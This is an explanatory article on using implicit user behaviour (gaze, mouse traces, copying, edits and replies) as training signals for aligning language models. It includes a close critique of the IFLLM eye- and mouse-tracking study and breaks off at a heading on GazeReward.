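# Implicit user signals as training data for language-model alignment: gaze, mouse movement, copying, edits and replies

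## What are implicit user signals, and where could they enter training?

A chatbot such as ChatGPT or Claude runs on a large language model, a program that writes text by predicting it piece by piece. Developers first train the model on a very large body of text, then adjust it so that its answers suit the people who will use it. This second stage, called alignment, relies mostly on judgements that people give when asked. Annotators, and sometimes users, score an answer or say which of two is better. Implicit user signals, by contrast, are the traces people leave while doing their own tasks, for example when they reread an answer, copy a paragraph from it or reply "that's not what I asked". A developer may be able to learn something about the answer from these traces.

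An implicit signal is behaviour that a user produces for their own purposes and that somebody later reads as evidence about an answer's quality. An explicit preference label is a judgement that a person gives on request, such as a rating, a thumbs-up or a choice between two answers. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) makes nearly the same distinction, noting that explicit feedback interrupts users, whereas developers can collect clicks and copies passively from logs. The two kinds of feedback also differ in consent. *Constraining Participation* (2024), a case study of ChatGPT's feedback features, contrasts users who choose to submit feedback with people whose data ends up in a training set, who take part passively and involuntarily. Implicit signals mostly involve this second kind of participation.

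### Three cases near the border

Under the definition above, a thumbs-up is explicit feedback even though users give it unprompted, because the button's only use is to deliver a verdict and the developer put it there to collect one. Microsoft's guideline for designers, *Encourage explicit feedback on individual system outputs*, also treats ratings of single outputs as explicit, even when the user initiates them. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a model at Meta on the heart emojis that users can attach to a chatbot's messages. They call these hearts implicit signals, in contrast to feedback from hired annotators who follow written guidelines. Under the definition above, a heart is explicit too, but it is a less clear case than a thumbs-up because people also use it socially, which adds some noise: Han and colleagues saw hearts cluster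 in emotional conversations with the chatbot, recommendations and personal writing, often as a warm way to end a chat.

In this literature, an implicit signal can be a clearly worded message. "No, shorter please" counts as implicit because the user typed it to get a shorter answer, and any use of it as a grade for the first answer comes later and from someone else. *Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) bases its method on the fact that a prompt gives a new instruction and often also conveys an opinion of the previous answer.

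A copied paragraph is the clearest case of the three. The user wants the text somewhere else and isn't trying to grade it, so the signal needs interpretation. People copy text to use it, to check it, or to show a colleague its mistakes.

### Why developers want such signals

Few users rate answers, but the commonly cited figure of 1–3% is poorly sourced. *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (Chang, Gomez and colleagues, 2026) gives it as the share of users who leave feedback such as a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and cites *DRIFT* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025). *DRIFT* cites a May 2024 blog post by Tuomas Lounamaa on the website of Nebuly, a company that sells firms insights into how people use their chatbots. Neither paper measured the rate itself. The notice for a Nebuly talk, *How to build your own LLM user feedback loop with Nebuly* (AI Accelerator Institute, 2025), puts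 it at less than 1%. Because Nebuly sells an alternative to ratings, it has an interest in a low number, and 1–3% is best taken as a rule of thumb.

Measured rates are consistent with this. Nam and colleagues examined nine weeks of logs from a coding assistant inside Google, covering 372 developers, about 6,300 conversations and about 36,000 turns. The developers gave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down on 0.6% of turns and in 2% of conversations. Automatic sentiment analysis of their prompts found a positive or negative signal in about 8% of turns. At Meta, Han and colleagues found heart reactions on roughly 0.1% of the chatbot's messages. These rates have different denominators (users in one case, and turns, conversations or messages in the others), so they can't be compared as estimates of the same quantity.

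How often users give ratings also depends heavily on how they are asked. *Sounding Board* (2018) describes a voice chatbot from Amazon's Alexa Prize competition, where the platform asked for a score from 1 to 5 at the end of each conversation. Of the 160,210 conversations that lasted three turns or more, 43% received a rating. So ratings are scarce partly because the buttons for giving them are usually small and unobtrusive. However, Chang and colleagues cite a 2018 field experiment with recommender systems which suggested that frequent requests for ratings can lower satisfaction. Ratings also come from an unrepresentative sample, according to Wang and colleagues in *DRIFT*, because the people who give them often hold extreme opinions.

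The precedent for training without ratings comes from search engines and recommender systems, whose operators have long trained ranking models on clicks. Chang and colleagues trace the practice to two papers, one by Oard and Kim in 1998 on implicit feedback for recommender systems and one by Joachims in 2002 on clickthrough data in search. If a user passes over the first two links on a results page and clicks the third, the click suggests that the third looked better than the two above it. Clicks are appealing as training data because users make these comparisons without being asked, and a busy search engine can record many of them at almost no cost.

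This arrangement doesn't work for a chatbot, which usually returns one finished text, so the user has nothing to choose between and no need to click in order to read. Some answers carry links, but Chang and colleagues note that users seldom follow them and that the rare click is hard to interpret. The user might be interested in the topic, or might distrust the answer and want to check it. Researchers therefore look for other signals, such as where the mouse went, what the user copied and what they typed next.

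### The standard training route

Such traces could replace part of the usual training procedure. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a fragment of one). The probability of a whole answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities. Researchers call the model being trained the policy, meaning a probability distribution over answers to a given prompt.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) comes first. Developers collect prompts with good example answers and adjust the policy to give each token of those answers a higher probability. Because SFT trains the policy to imitate examples, it offers no way to record that one passable answer was better than another.

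Preference pairs fill the gap. Each pair holds two answers to one prompt, with one marked as preferred (or "chosen") and the other as rejected. From many pairs developers can fit a reward model, a second model that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a number, the reward $r$. The usual link between rewards and choices is the Bradley-Terry model, which statisticians devised for paired comparisons of any kind:

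$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Suppose the reward model gives answer A a reward of 2.0 and answer B a reward of 0.5. From the difference of 1.5, the formula predicts that people will prefer A about 82% of the time. If the annotator chose A, the training loss (the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual choice) is small, about 0.20. If the annotator chose B, the loss is about 1.70, and training pushes the two rewards closer together or reverses their order. Rewards of 12.0 and 10.5 would give the same 82%, because rewards are meaningful only relative to each other.

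Once developers have a reward model, they can use it for reinforcement learning. The policy writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training raises the probability of answers that score well. Most versions add a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model, because optimizing the score without a limit tends to produce answers that the reward model overrates. This two-stage procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

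Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the policy directly on the pairs, without a separate reward model or a reinforcement-learning stage. It keeps a frozen copy of the starting model for reference. For each pair, DPO calculates how much the policy has raised the probability of each answer relative to the frozen copy. It then puts the difference between the two results into the Bradley-Terry formula in place of the difference between the two rewards. The loss falls as this difference grows in favour of the chosen answer. A pair has a large effect on training while the policy has it in the wrong order, and little effect once the policy clearly favours the chosen answer.

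The DPO loss depends on the gap between the chosen and rejected answers, so it can fall even when both become less probable. Chang and colleagues found that this often happened, with the rejected answer's probability falling more. They corrected it by adding an SFT term that keeps up the probability of the chosen answer. As is typical in the field, they first ran SFT on all the collected answers, then DPO on the pairs.

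### Where a signal can enter

The earliest point at which implicit signals could enter training is the choice of SFT examples. In *DRIFT*, Wang and colleagues describe a "self-feeding" chatbot that Hancock and colleagues built in 2019. It estimated during the conversation whether the user was satisfied, kept the satisfactory turns as new training examples, and asked for explicit feedback when it detected dissatisfaction. Nam and colleagues suggest a similar filter for developer chats, which would automatically select strongly positive and strongly negative conversations for fine-tuning data. Signals tied to single words can also determine how much each part of an example answer influences training. Zhang and colleagues (2025), cited by Chang and colleagues, use eye-tracking data to weight each token in SFT for code models.

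A signal can also replace the annotator's label, so that the reward model learns to predict the user's behaviour from the text alone. *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue* (Pang, Roller and colleagues, 2023) did this with 3.1 million messages from BlenderBot, Meta's earlier public chatbot. One version counted a bot message as good if the user replied at all, and another counted it as good if the reply had at least 20 words. The classifier then picked the best of 20 candidate messages, which improved the bot's messages without retraining it. Han and colleagues predicted heart reactions and used the prediction as one of three rewards in reinforcement learning.

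These labels usually apply to a single answer, since a user copies or hearts one message and never sees an alternative. The reward model then estimates the probability of a positive label, without a Bradley-Terry comparison between answers. Negative labels are unreliable because a satisfied user may read the answer and leave without reacting.

The signal can also serve as an input to the reward model instead of as its label. Chang and colleagues recorded mouse movement and webcam gaze in a dataset named IFLLM, and they kept the user's explicit choice between two answers as the label. Their reward model predicts that choice from the traces and simple facts about the text, such as its length. It can score an answer only after a person has read it, so every new round of training requires new readers, which Chang and colleagues list among their limitations. Using the signal as the label avoids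 this problem, because the reward model then needs only text and can score a million new answers overnight.

Signals can form preference pairs directly. If a user rewrites an answer, the original can serve as the rejected text and the edited version as the chosen one. A dissatisfied reply identifies only a rejected answer, so *DRIFT*, by Wang and colleagues, has the current policy write a new answer to serve as the chosen one. The complaint is evidence against the first answer, but nobody has read the second. The method assumes the second is better, and a benchmark can test that assumption only on average.

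Training can also change token probabilities without forming a label. The probability a model gives to a token depends on the text that precedes it. If that text includes the message "no, shorter please", the same model should give lower probabilities to the padding in its own earlier answer. Training can then move the probabilities the model computes without the message towards those it computes with the message. This is called self-distillation, because the model provides its own training target. It uses more of what the user wrote than a good-or-bad label would, but it depends on the model's ability to understand the reply.

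### What each signal can carry

The best of these places to use a signal in training depends largely on how precisely the signal can be linked to specific parts of the text, and on whether dissatisfied users produce a different signal from users who are just silent.

| Signal | Device or software needed | Part of the answer covered | Can it express disapproval? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaze | Eye tracker, or a webcam with calibration | Single words with a good tracker, a rough area with a webcam | Only by inference, for instance from an answer left half read |
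| Mouse movement | Mouse or trackpad, and a page that logs positions | An area of the text, often summed over the whole answer | Only by inference, as with gaze |
| Copying | A chat page that logs copy events | The copied passage or the whole answer | No; an uncopied answer may be good or bad |
| Acceptance | An editor that offers suggestions | The whole suggestion | Weakly; a user may dismiss a good suggestion that came at a bad moment |
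| Edits | An editor that stores the text before and after | Single tokens | Yes, through deletions and replacements |
| Follow-up messages | The chat log | Usually the whole answer, sometimes a part that the user names | Yes, in words |
| Session length | Server logs | The whole conversation | Not reliably |

Acceptance is a signal from code completion, where a programmer accepts or ignores a proposed line. Nam and colleagues point out that it does not transfer well to chat. For example, someone who asks a chatbot to explain an error has no suggestion to accept or ignore.

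Much of the research uses follow-up messages, perhaps because they need no special equipment and can express disapproval. They express it much more often than approval. In the Google logs, about 7% of turns carried negative sentiment and about 1% positive. The imbalance is smaller in WildFeedback, a public dataset drawn from conversations with ChatGPT. *DRIFT* reports that automatic labelling found dissatisfaction in about 12% of those conversations and satisfaction in about 5%. Copying, by contrast, can show approval but not disapproval. A developer who relied on either signal alone would have plenty of examples of one kind of reaction and would have to guess at the other.

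Session length is the easiest signal in the table to collect and the hardest to interpret. *Neural Response Ranking for Social Conversation* (2018) used it as a training label for another Alexa Prize chatbot, because users had rated fewer than half of the conversations and some had given good scores to plainly bad ones. Using length made every conversation usable, but according to the paper, misunderstandings and speech-recognition errors can also prolong a conversation. In a tool for work, long conversations may mostly reflect such problems. Nam and colleagues found that conversations with negative sentiment lasted about 10 turns, compared with about 6 for positive ones and 4 for neutral ones.

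## Can mouse movement and webcam gaze show which answer a user prefers?

A chat page can record mouse movements and, with permission, webcam images while a user reads an answer, so a developer could learn something even from people who leave without copying, editing or replying. The developer must first infer from the cursor or webcam images which text the person was reading, and then infer from how they read it what they thought of the answer. Researchers in web search had studied how cursor movement relates to gaze long before chatbots became popular. Chang and colleagues built their dataset, IFLLM, to infer preferences from such recordings, and they describe it as the first to combine mouse and gaze traces with people's stated choices between chatbot answers.

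### How closely the cursor follows the eye

Search researchers were drawn to cursor movement because it is cheap to record. *Measurement and Modeling of Eye-mouse Behavior* (Navalpakkam, Jentzsch and colleagues, 2013) put the price of a commercial eye tracker at $15,000 or more and noted that laboratory studies typically had 10 to 30 participants. A short script on a web page can log every visitor's cursor.

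However, people use the mouse in different ways while they read. *Eye-Mouse Coordination Patterns on Web Search Results Pages* (Rodden, Fu and colleagues, 2008), a Google study with usable eye recordings from 25 people, found that many participants left the mouse alone until they were ready to click. On seven tasks without one obvious target, participants used the mouse more actively in 78 of 175 page visits. Most often they moved it down the page, roughly level with the text they were reading (56 visits). In 28 visits they left it on the most promising result so far while they looked at others, and in 18 they ran it along a line of text. Leaving the pointer on a favourite makes the mouse a poor guide to where someone is looking, but it could help predict which result they prefer.

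The distance between cursor and gaze also depends on the page. Huang, White and Dumais (2011), in *No Clicks, No Problem*, recorded 38 people using Bing. The average distance was 178 pixels on results pages and 215 pixels on the pages people opened from them, perhaps because those pages varied more in layout and content. A chatbot's answer is continuous prose, so it may be more like the opened pages than like a list of results.

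The same paper analyzed cursor movements from 366,473 searches by Microsoft employees. One aim was to interpret searches that ended without a click. Some people who didn't click had found what they wanted on the results page, and others had given up. Similarly, a chatbot user who reads an answer and leaves may have found what they wanted or given up.

*User See, User Point* (Huang, White and Buscher, 2012) analysed the Bing eye-tracking recordings in more detail, using 36 of the 38 people. The cursor trailed the eye for every participant, by about 700 milliseconds on average, and was idle 58.8% of the time. The median distance between cursor and gaze was 233 pixels when the cursor was idle, 150 when people traced text with it, and 74 when they clicked. Average distances for individuals ranged from about 130 to about 280 pixels.

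The 2012 study then used a linear model to predict gaze from the cursor's position, the time since the page had loaded, how long the cursor had been still and where it went next. The model cut the typical error from 237 pixels to 181. The researchers tested it on each participant after fitting it on the other 35. A commercial product would also have to predict gaze for people outside its training data, since most of its users have never sat in front of an eye tracker.

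Navalpakkam and colleagues compared mouse and eye movements on results pages with a second column. They reported $r^2$, the share of the variation in one measure that the other accounts for. It was below 0.05 for the exact position at a given moment, 0.44 for the furthest point reached down the page, and 0.89 for the share of time spent in each large area of the page. The cursor was therefore nearly useless for telling which word a person was looking at, but good for telling how they divided their time between areas. Even the time shares contained errors, because some people left the mouse in empty space. When the right-hand column was blank, it received 9% of mouse time but under 1% of gaze time. The researchers concluded that the mouse is a weak proxy for eye tracking and cannot replace it.

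Two chatbot answers shown side by side each take up a large area of the screen, so comparing them is one of the easier uses of cursor data.

### How IFLLM recorded its readers

Chang and colleagues recruited people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks. Workers chose topics from a list of Wikipedia titles that were popular but not the most popular, so that most people would have heard of them without knowing much about them. They had to ask at least three questions per topic and spend at least 90 seconds on the conversation. The answers came from DeepSeek V3, GPT-4o Mini, Claude Sonnet (first version 3.5, then 4.5) and Llama 3.3 70B.

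In the paired version, two different models answered each question in side-by-side boxes. The worker had to scroll to read all of a long answer. Before asking the next question, the worker rated the answers from 1 to 5 and chose the better one. The single-answer version had one box, and the worker compared the current answer with the previous one. About every 0.1 seconds, the website logged the mouse position, the estimated gaze position, and the character of text at each.

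The gaze estimates came from WebGazer, free software that runs in a web browser. Papoutsaki, Daskalova and colleagues, in *WebGazer*, describe its method, which starts by finding the eyes in the webcam image. It shrinks each eye to a patch of 6 by 10 grey pixels, so that both eyes together give 120 numbers. It then needs examples that connect those numbers to points on the screen, and it gets them from clicks, on the assumption that people look at what they click. Ridge regression, a form of linear regression that keeps its coefficients small, fits the connection. For the horizontal position it finds the weights $w$ that minimise

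$$\sum_i (D_i - w \cdot v_i)^2 + \lambda \lVert w \rVert^2$$

where $v_i$ is the list of 120 numbers at click $i$ and $D_i$ is the click's horizontal position. The second term penalises large weights, which keeps a handful of clicks from producing wild predictions. A second regression does the same for the vertical position. One variant also learns from the moving cursor, at half the weight of a click or less.

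In a remote test with 76 people, the two best variants missed by 175 and 210 pixels on average. In a small comparison with a commercial tracker, the average error was 4.17 degrees of visual angle, or about 4 centimetres on the screen at the test's viewing distance of 59 centimetres. The trackers in the Bing studies were accurate to half a degree. The webcam figures are only a rough guide to IFLLM, because Brown University's project website says the current software no longer matches the version in the published papers. Chang and colleagues used large type and wide line spacing to compensate for the imprecision. They also had workers calibrate the tracker at the start of each session and required an accuracy of at least 70%.

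WebGazer can learn where people look from where they click and move the cursor, so its gaze estimates may contain some information about the mouse. Chang and colleagues describe the initial calibration, but not whether the software kept learning from the cursor while people read. If it did, some of the agreement between mouse and gaze in IFLLM is an artefact, and a model "without mouse data" still gets a little mouse information through the gaze estimates.

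The researchers removed 24 of the 83 workers from the dataset after checking the gaze recordings and the short summaries that workers wrote of their conversations. This left 59 workers. Just 27 people completed 80% of the tasks.

The dataset's size is unclear. Chang and colleagues count 1,336 recordings, 695 paired and 641 single, but they give this total both for all 83 workers and for the 59 who remained. They also call the 695 pairs "tasks" in one place and "queries" in another. A task was a conversation of at least three questions, so 695 paired tasks would have produced more than 2,000 labelled comparisons. The figures more likely count individual questions, which fits the single-answer data. Of 641 questions in conversations of about three, roughly 430 would have an earlier answer to compare with. Workers preferred the earlier answer about 30% of the time, and the researchers balanced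 the two outcomes by discarding some of the rest. This would leave around 260 examples, close to the 248 they report.

If so, the 695 pairs come from at most about 230 conversations. Pairs from one conversation share a reader, a topic and both language models, so the 695 pairs provide less independent evidence than 695 separate comparisons would.

### How people read the answers

On average, workers gave the opening of an answer more attention than the rest, but where they looked depended on the layout. They looked mostly at the first words in the right-hand box, and at the end of the first line and the start of the lines below in the left-hand box. They also read the left answer faster than the right. When the screen showed only one answer, they finished early and reread parts of it.

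Answer length strongly affected how people read. They reached the end of a short answer quickly and then reread it, but in a long answer they stayed near the beginning for longer and moved on slowly. Chang and colleagues found only a weak correlation between mouse and gaze positions as people read short answers. The correlation was strong for medium and long answers because readers had to move the mouse to the box to scroll.

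This agreement is looser than it may seem, because anyone who reads a long text to the end moves both eye and mouse from top to bottom. The two positions will therefore correlate even if they are several lines apart, which is compatible with the near-zero relationship that Navalpakkam and colleagues found for exact positions. This shared downward movement also means that the mouse is informative partly because of the page's design. The correlation might be much weaker if answers never scroll, or if people scroll with the keyboard.

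Averages hide most of the variety in how people read. When the researchers plotted ten randomly chosen readings, the gaze paths often jumped backwards and forwards and looked very different from one another. They then sorted all the gaze paths into clusters. Many people read the answer, quickly or slowly, and then paused to rate it or type. Others read up to some point and turned back, and some hardly read the answer at all. This variety makes it hard to write a simple rule such as "the user prefers the answer they looked at longer", which is a reason to let an algorithm find the patterns.

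### Predicting the choice from the traces

The reward model in IFLLM takes summaries of each recording as input. Some measure time, such as how long the gaze or mouse stayed on each answer, and the difference and ratio between those two times. Others measure progress through the text. Suppose the reader's gaze reaches character 1,150 of 1,200 in the left answer and character 400 of 1,000 in the right. The model receives both positions, the same positions as shares of each answer's length (0.96 and 0.40), and a +1 to indicate that the left figure is larger. It also receives the average reading position in each of 20 equal slices of time. Nearly all of these features have separate versions for gaze and mouse. The only features of the text are the lengths of the question and the two answers.

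A random forest turns these numbers into a prediction by combining the predictions of many small decision trees, each built from a different random sample of the data. A tree sorts examples by a series of yes-or-no tests, such as whether the mouse stayed on the left answer for more than 20 seconds. Chang and colleagues used 100 trees with at most five tests in a row. They preferred this to logistic regression, which did worse, because the meaning of one feature can depend on another. For instance, gaze contributed much more to the forest's predictions when the answers were short, since people often don't move the mouse to a text they can read without scrolling.

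The time a worker spent on each answer and the furthest character they read were among the most important features. With everything else held constant, the further the worker had read in the right-hand answer, the more likely the forest was to predict that they preferred it. A few more characters made little difference if the worker had barely started or had almost finished.

The worker's choice was difficult to predict from the text. Without training, Claude Sonnet 4.6 picked the preferred answer 53% of the time and Gemma 4 31B 55%, where guessing would give about 50%. Three smaller models trained on the text of the pairs reached between 55% and 56%. The researchers attribute this to popular models rarely making mistakes that a reader new to the topic would notice. On the 695 pairs, the random forest reached 64.2% with both mouse and gaze data, 62.7% without the gaze data and 60.9% without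 the mouse data.

The gain from text to behaviour is large enough to take seriously, but 64.2% is probably too high an estimate. All the accuracies come from five-fold cross-validation, in which the researchers divide the pairs into five parts and predict each part with a model trained on the other four. However, they had first trained a forest on all the data and kept the 50 features with the highest weights, so the selection used the pairs that later served as the test. With well over 100 candidate features (the time slices alone account for 80), some will match the workers' choices by luck, and selecting features on all the data will tend to keep those. A forest with all features avoids this problem and scored 60.7%. It also included many useless features, which can lower accuracy, so the true figure for a careful selection may lie between 60.7% and 64.2%. Repeating the selection inside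 each training set would give an estimate without this bias.

The same doubt applies to the contribution of each signal, because the forests without mouse or without gaze data used subsets of the same 50 features. Accuracy was 62.7% with mouse data alone and 64.2% with both signals, a difference of about ten pairs. With 695 pairs, an accuracy in this range has a standard error of nearly two percentage points, so the evidence that gaze adds something to mouse data is weak. The evidence that mouse data adds something to gaze is somewhat better, with a difference of about 23 pairs.

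Part of the gain may come from the change of algorithm, because Chang and colleagues compare language models that use the text with a forest that uses behaviour. They report no forest trained on length alone. They also gave the behavioural features to one language model, ModernBERT, as text. Its accuracy rose from 55.5% (standard error 3.5 points) to 59.0%, which suggests that behaviour helps, but less strongly than the difference between 55% and 64% does.

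It is also unclear how well the forest would do with new people. In the method section, the researchers describe five-fold cross-validation without mentioning whether they kept all of one worker's pairs in the same fold. If they didn't, the forest was trained on some readings by the people it was tested on, and perhaps on other questions from the same conversation. A worker who preferred the left-hand model's first answer may well have preferred its second. The forest's inputs didn't include workers' identities, and adding the identity of the five most active workers didn't help. But reading habits such as speed or scrolling could still distinguish one worker from another. Testing on one unseen person at a time, as Huang and colleagues did in their 2012 study, would rule this out.

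The workers knew they would have to choose between the answers, so they were reading to compare them. Some features also include the time they spent filling in the ratings. The researchers estimated when this happened and built a version of many features without those periods, but the forest could also use the version covering the whole recording. That version includes movements workers made while deciding on a rating, such as going back to an answer. Ordinary users don't have to make these decisions, so their mouse movements may reveal less. IFLLM's recordings are therefore only partly implicit if an implicit signal is defined as behaviour for the user's own purposes.

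Ordinary chat also usually shows one answer at a time, and the results are weaker in that setting. When the forest predicted a worker's 1-to-5 rating of a single answer, its $R^2$ was about 0.05, meaning it explained about 5% of the variation in ratings. Workers rarely changed their scores within a session and may have used the scale differently from one another, which makes the ratings hard to predict. Predicting which of two successive answers was better worked about as well as the paired version, with 62.9% accuracy, but there were only 248 examples.

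### Training policies on the predictions

To test whether the reward model leads to better answers, Chang and colleagues used its predicted preferences to train eight small language models with between 1 and 4 billion parameters. These included old models such as GPT-2 XL and newer ones from the Llama and Qwen families. After SFT, they trained each model with one round of DPO, using the answer the reward model favoured as the chosen one in each pair. For comparison, they also ran DPO with the workers' own choices.

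They had each model answer 300 questions from the single-answer conversations before and after DPO. GPT-4.1 mini served as the LLM judge, a language model that scores answers in place of people. It saw both answers and scored each from 1 to 10. The gain in the table is the average score after DPO minus the average score before it, over 2,400 comparisons.

| Source of the preferences | Agreement with the worker's choice | Gain over SFT |
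|---|---|---|
| The worker's own choice | 100% by definition | 0.11 |
| ModernBERT, text only | 55.5% | 0.12 |
| ModernBERT, text and behaviour | 59.0% | 0.20 |
| Forest with gaze, without mouse | 60.9% | 0.11 |
| Forest with mouse, without gaze | 62.7% | 0.35 |
| Forest with mouse and gaze | 64.2% | 0.19 |

The forest that used both gaze and mouse movement agreed with the workers most often, raising accuracy from 55% to 64%. But its policies improved by little more than half as much as those of the mouse-only forest, which nearly tripled the improvement from DPO, from 0.12 to 0.35. In the paper's abstract, both results are mistakenly attributed to a single reward model.

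The researchers suspect that the full forest overfitted to noise in the webcam data, which hurt the policies on long answers in particular. This is plausible, since a policy learns from every label, and two reward models with similar accuracy can be wrong about different pairs. The confidence of the predictions matters too. Chang and colleagues used a variant called rDPO, which Chowdhury and colleagues designed for noisy preferences, because it can put more emphasis on pairs where the reward model is confident. A slightly less accurate reward model could therefore train a better policy if its confidence were a better guide to when it is right. The paper doesn't report how well the forests' confidence matched their accuracy.

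Chance could also explain the difference. Each gain has a standard error of about 0.05, so the difference between 0.35 and 0.19 is roughly twice its standard error if the two estimates are independent. The standard errors reflect differences between answers to the test questions, and probably not the variation from retraining every policy. Still, the mouse-only forest's advantage doesn't come from a single model. All eight models scored higher after DPO with its labels, by between 0.17 and 0.68 points, whereas two scored lower after DPO with the workers' own choices.

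The judge's scores for a single model vary between comparisons, however, so the averages in the table are much more reliable than results for any one model. The same OLMo2 1B model after SFT scored 4.23 when compared with the mouse-only policy and 4.62 when compared with the policy trained on workers' choices, perhaps because the judge scored the two answers together and one affected its score for the other. This difference of about 0.4 is larger than any of the average gains. Over all eight models, such differences nearly cancel out, and the SFT average stays close to 4.85 in every comparison.

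The mouse-only policies also didn't win by writing longer answers, which LLM judges often favour. Their answers were about 11% shorter than the SFT model's. Their gain was largest on long answers, as one would expect if mouse data is informative because it captures scrolling.

The low gain from the workers' own choices is the strangest result in the table, because the reward models were trying to predict exactly those choices. The comparison is uneven, however. A worker's choice has no confidence attached, so the researchers trained on it with ordinary DPO instead of rDPO, and they attribute its weak result to this difference. Training on both sources with the same loss would test that explanation. The workers' choices may also have been noisy and the forest smoothed them out, or GPT-4.1 mini's judgments may differ from the workers'. The result doesn't establish that mouse movement is better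 than asking people, which depends on how useful a noisy label is compared with a stated one.

The leak in the feature selection matters less here than it did for accuracy. It would bring the predicted labels closer to the workers' choices, but training directly on those choices produced only a small gain. The 300 test questions also came from a different part of the dataset.

Chang and colleagues ran a small check with human judges, using one model, Llama 3.2 3B, and 30 questions. Two workers judged each comparison and searched the web to verify facts. The check included the policies trained with the full forest and with the text-only model, but not the one trained with the mouse-only forest, which produced the best result.

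The paper gives two different figures for the text-only model's human score on overall quality. In the detailed breakdown, the full forest's policy improved over SFT by 0.383, and the text-only model's policy fell by 0.051. A shorter summary gives the text-only figure as −0.407, which the breakdown lists as the result of a separate question where workers compared the two answers directly. The other figures beside it in the short summary match the breakdown's row for overall quality, so −0.407 looks like a copying mistake and −0.051 the right value. If so, the full forest leads on overall quality by about 0.43 points instead of 0.79. It leads by more on the direct comparison, with 0.333 against −0.407.

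Human judges rated the full forest's policy higher than the SFT version overall and on relevance and factuality, but slightly lower on informativeness. Only the overall and relevance gains were statistically significant. The judges did not agree closely with one another. The rank correlation between two judges' overall scores, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none, was 0.25 for one policy and 0.35 for the other. GPT-4.1 mini's scores correlated with the human judges' at 0.50 and 0.36, which the researchers take as support for using it as a judge.

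The overall scores from GPT-4.1 mini, the judge behind the main result, still did not match the human result. On the same 30 questions, both policies had the same gain of 0.470. On all 300 questions for Llama 3.2 3B, the text-only model's policy scored highest, with a gain of 0.54 against 0.38 for the full forest and 0.26 for the mouse-only one. In the only human comparison, which used that model, people preferred the policy trained on behaviour. A larger human comparison that included the mouse-only policies would be the most useful next test.

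### A reward model that needs a reader

Apart from three text lengths, all of the forest's inputs are measurements of a reader. So even if its accuracy holds up, it can't be used on a new answer until someone has read that answer, which doesn't fit the usual RLHF loop.

DPO let Chang and colleagues avoid this problem for one round of training. Workers had already read both answers in every pair, so the forest could label all the pairs, and training needed no further predictions. But the trained policy writes different answers from the ones in the dataset, so a second round would need new recordings.

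IFLLM's rules required at least 90 seconds for three questions, or about 30 seconds each. At that rate, a million new answers would take over 8,000 hours of paid reading. A company with a popular chatbot could instead collect the traces from its own users, who read that many answers anyway. But it would have to show each intermediate version of the policy to real users before it could score that version. It also couldn't use the forest to filter out bad answers before people see them, which Pang and colleagues did for BlenderBot with their text classifier.

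A text-only reward model trained on labels derived from behaviour would not need a reader when scoring answers. Chang and colleagues did not test this, and their results suggest that it would take far more data, since models trained on the text of 695 pairs with the workers' actual choices did little better than guessing.

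## What does eye tracking add to a reward model?

The reward model in IFLLM works only on answers that somebody has already read. Some researchers avoid this limit by estimating how people would read an answer and giving the reward model that estimate along with the text. Others record readers in a laboratory with equipment far more precise than a webcam. Both groups describe gaze as a kind of human feedback, but only recordings show what a particular reader did.

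### What an eye tracker records

*Gaze Patterns Predict Preference and Confidence in Pairwise AI Image Evaluation* (Papadopoulos, Navaneethan and colleagues, 2026) used a laboratory eye tracker, the Tobii Pro Fusion, which measured where participants were looking 250 times a second. Its average error was 0.76 degrees, or about 0.8 centimetres on a screen 60 centimetres away, compared with about 4 centimetres for the webcam software used in IFLLM.

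When people read, their eyes rest on one spot for a moment and then jump to another. Researchers call the rest a fixation, the jump a saccade, and a jump back to earlier text a regression. Software finds fixations by applying a rule to the raw measurements. For example, Papadopoulos and colleagues counted a fixation whenever the gaze stayed within 1 degree for at least 100 milliseconds. Eye trackers also record pupil size, which varies with mental effort but also with screen brightness.

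For work on text, researchers usually convert the fixations into a few numbers per word. Suppose a reader's eye lands on the word "astrophotography" for 220 milliseconds, jumps back to an earlier word for 180, returns for 240 and then moves on. The first fixation duration is 220 milliseconds, the number of fixations is 2, and the total reading time is 460 milliseconds. Go-past time runs from the first fixation until the eye moves past the word to the right, so it includes the look back and comes to 640 milliseconds. A fifth measure, the proportion of readers who fixated the word, needs recordings from several people, and none of the five uses pupil size.

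Language models work with tokens, so these numbers need converting again. *Seeing Eye to AI* (Lopez-Cardona, Segura and colleagues, 2024) shows how, using the same word, "astrophotography". One tokenizer (the program that cuts text into tokens) splits it into three tokens, with reading times of 11.23, 11.49 and 10.16 on an arbitrary scale. Another splits it into five, counting the line break before it. The conversion adds the three values and divides the total equally among the five tokens, giving each 6.58. In a second version, the first token gets the whole word's value and the others get zero. Either way, the reward model receives no real information about where within a word people looked.

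### Recorded and predicted gaze

Recording readers' gaze is expensive, and the large preference datasets don't include it. Several groups have therefore trained models to predict how long people will look at each word of a text. The training data are real gaze recordings, so the predictions reflect how people generally read. But the models use only the text as input, so their predictions for an answer are the same whether a reader likes it or gives up halfway.

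Information theory makes the difference exact. Let $X$ be the prompt and the answer, $Y$ the reader's verdict, and $\hat{G} = f(X)$ the predicted gaze. Then

$$I(Y; \hat{G} \mid X) = 0$$

The conditional mutual information $I(Y; \hat{G} \mid X)$ measures how much information the predicted gaze $\hat{G}$ adds about $Y$ once the text $X$ is known. It is zero however good the predictor is, because anyone with the text could compute $\hat{G}$. For recorded gaze $G$, $I(Y; G \mid X)$ can be above zero, because the recording depends on the reader as well as the text.

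Predicted gaze can still be useful. A reward model trained on a few thousand pairs won't learn everything relevant in the text, and marking the words people dwell on may help it learn more from the same data. However, predicted gaze isn't strictly an implicit signal, because no user produced it.

### GazeReward

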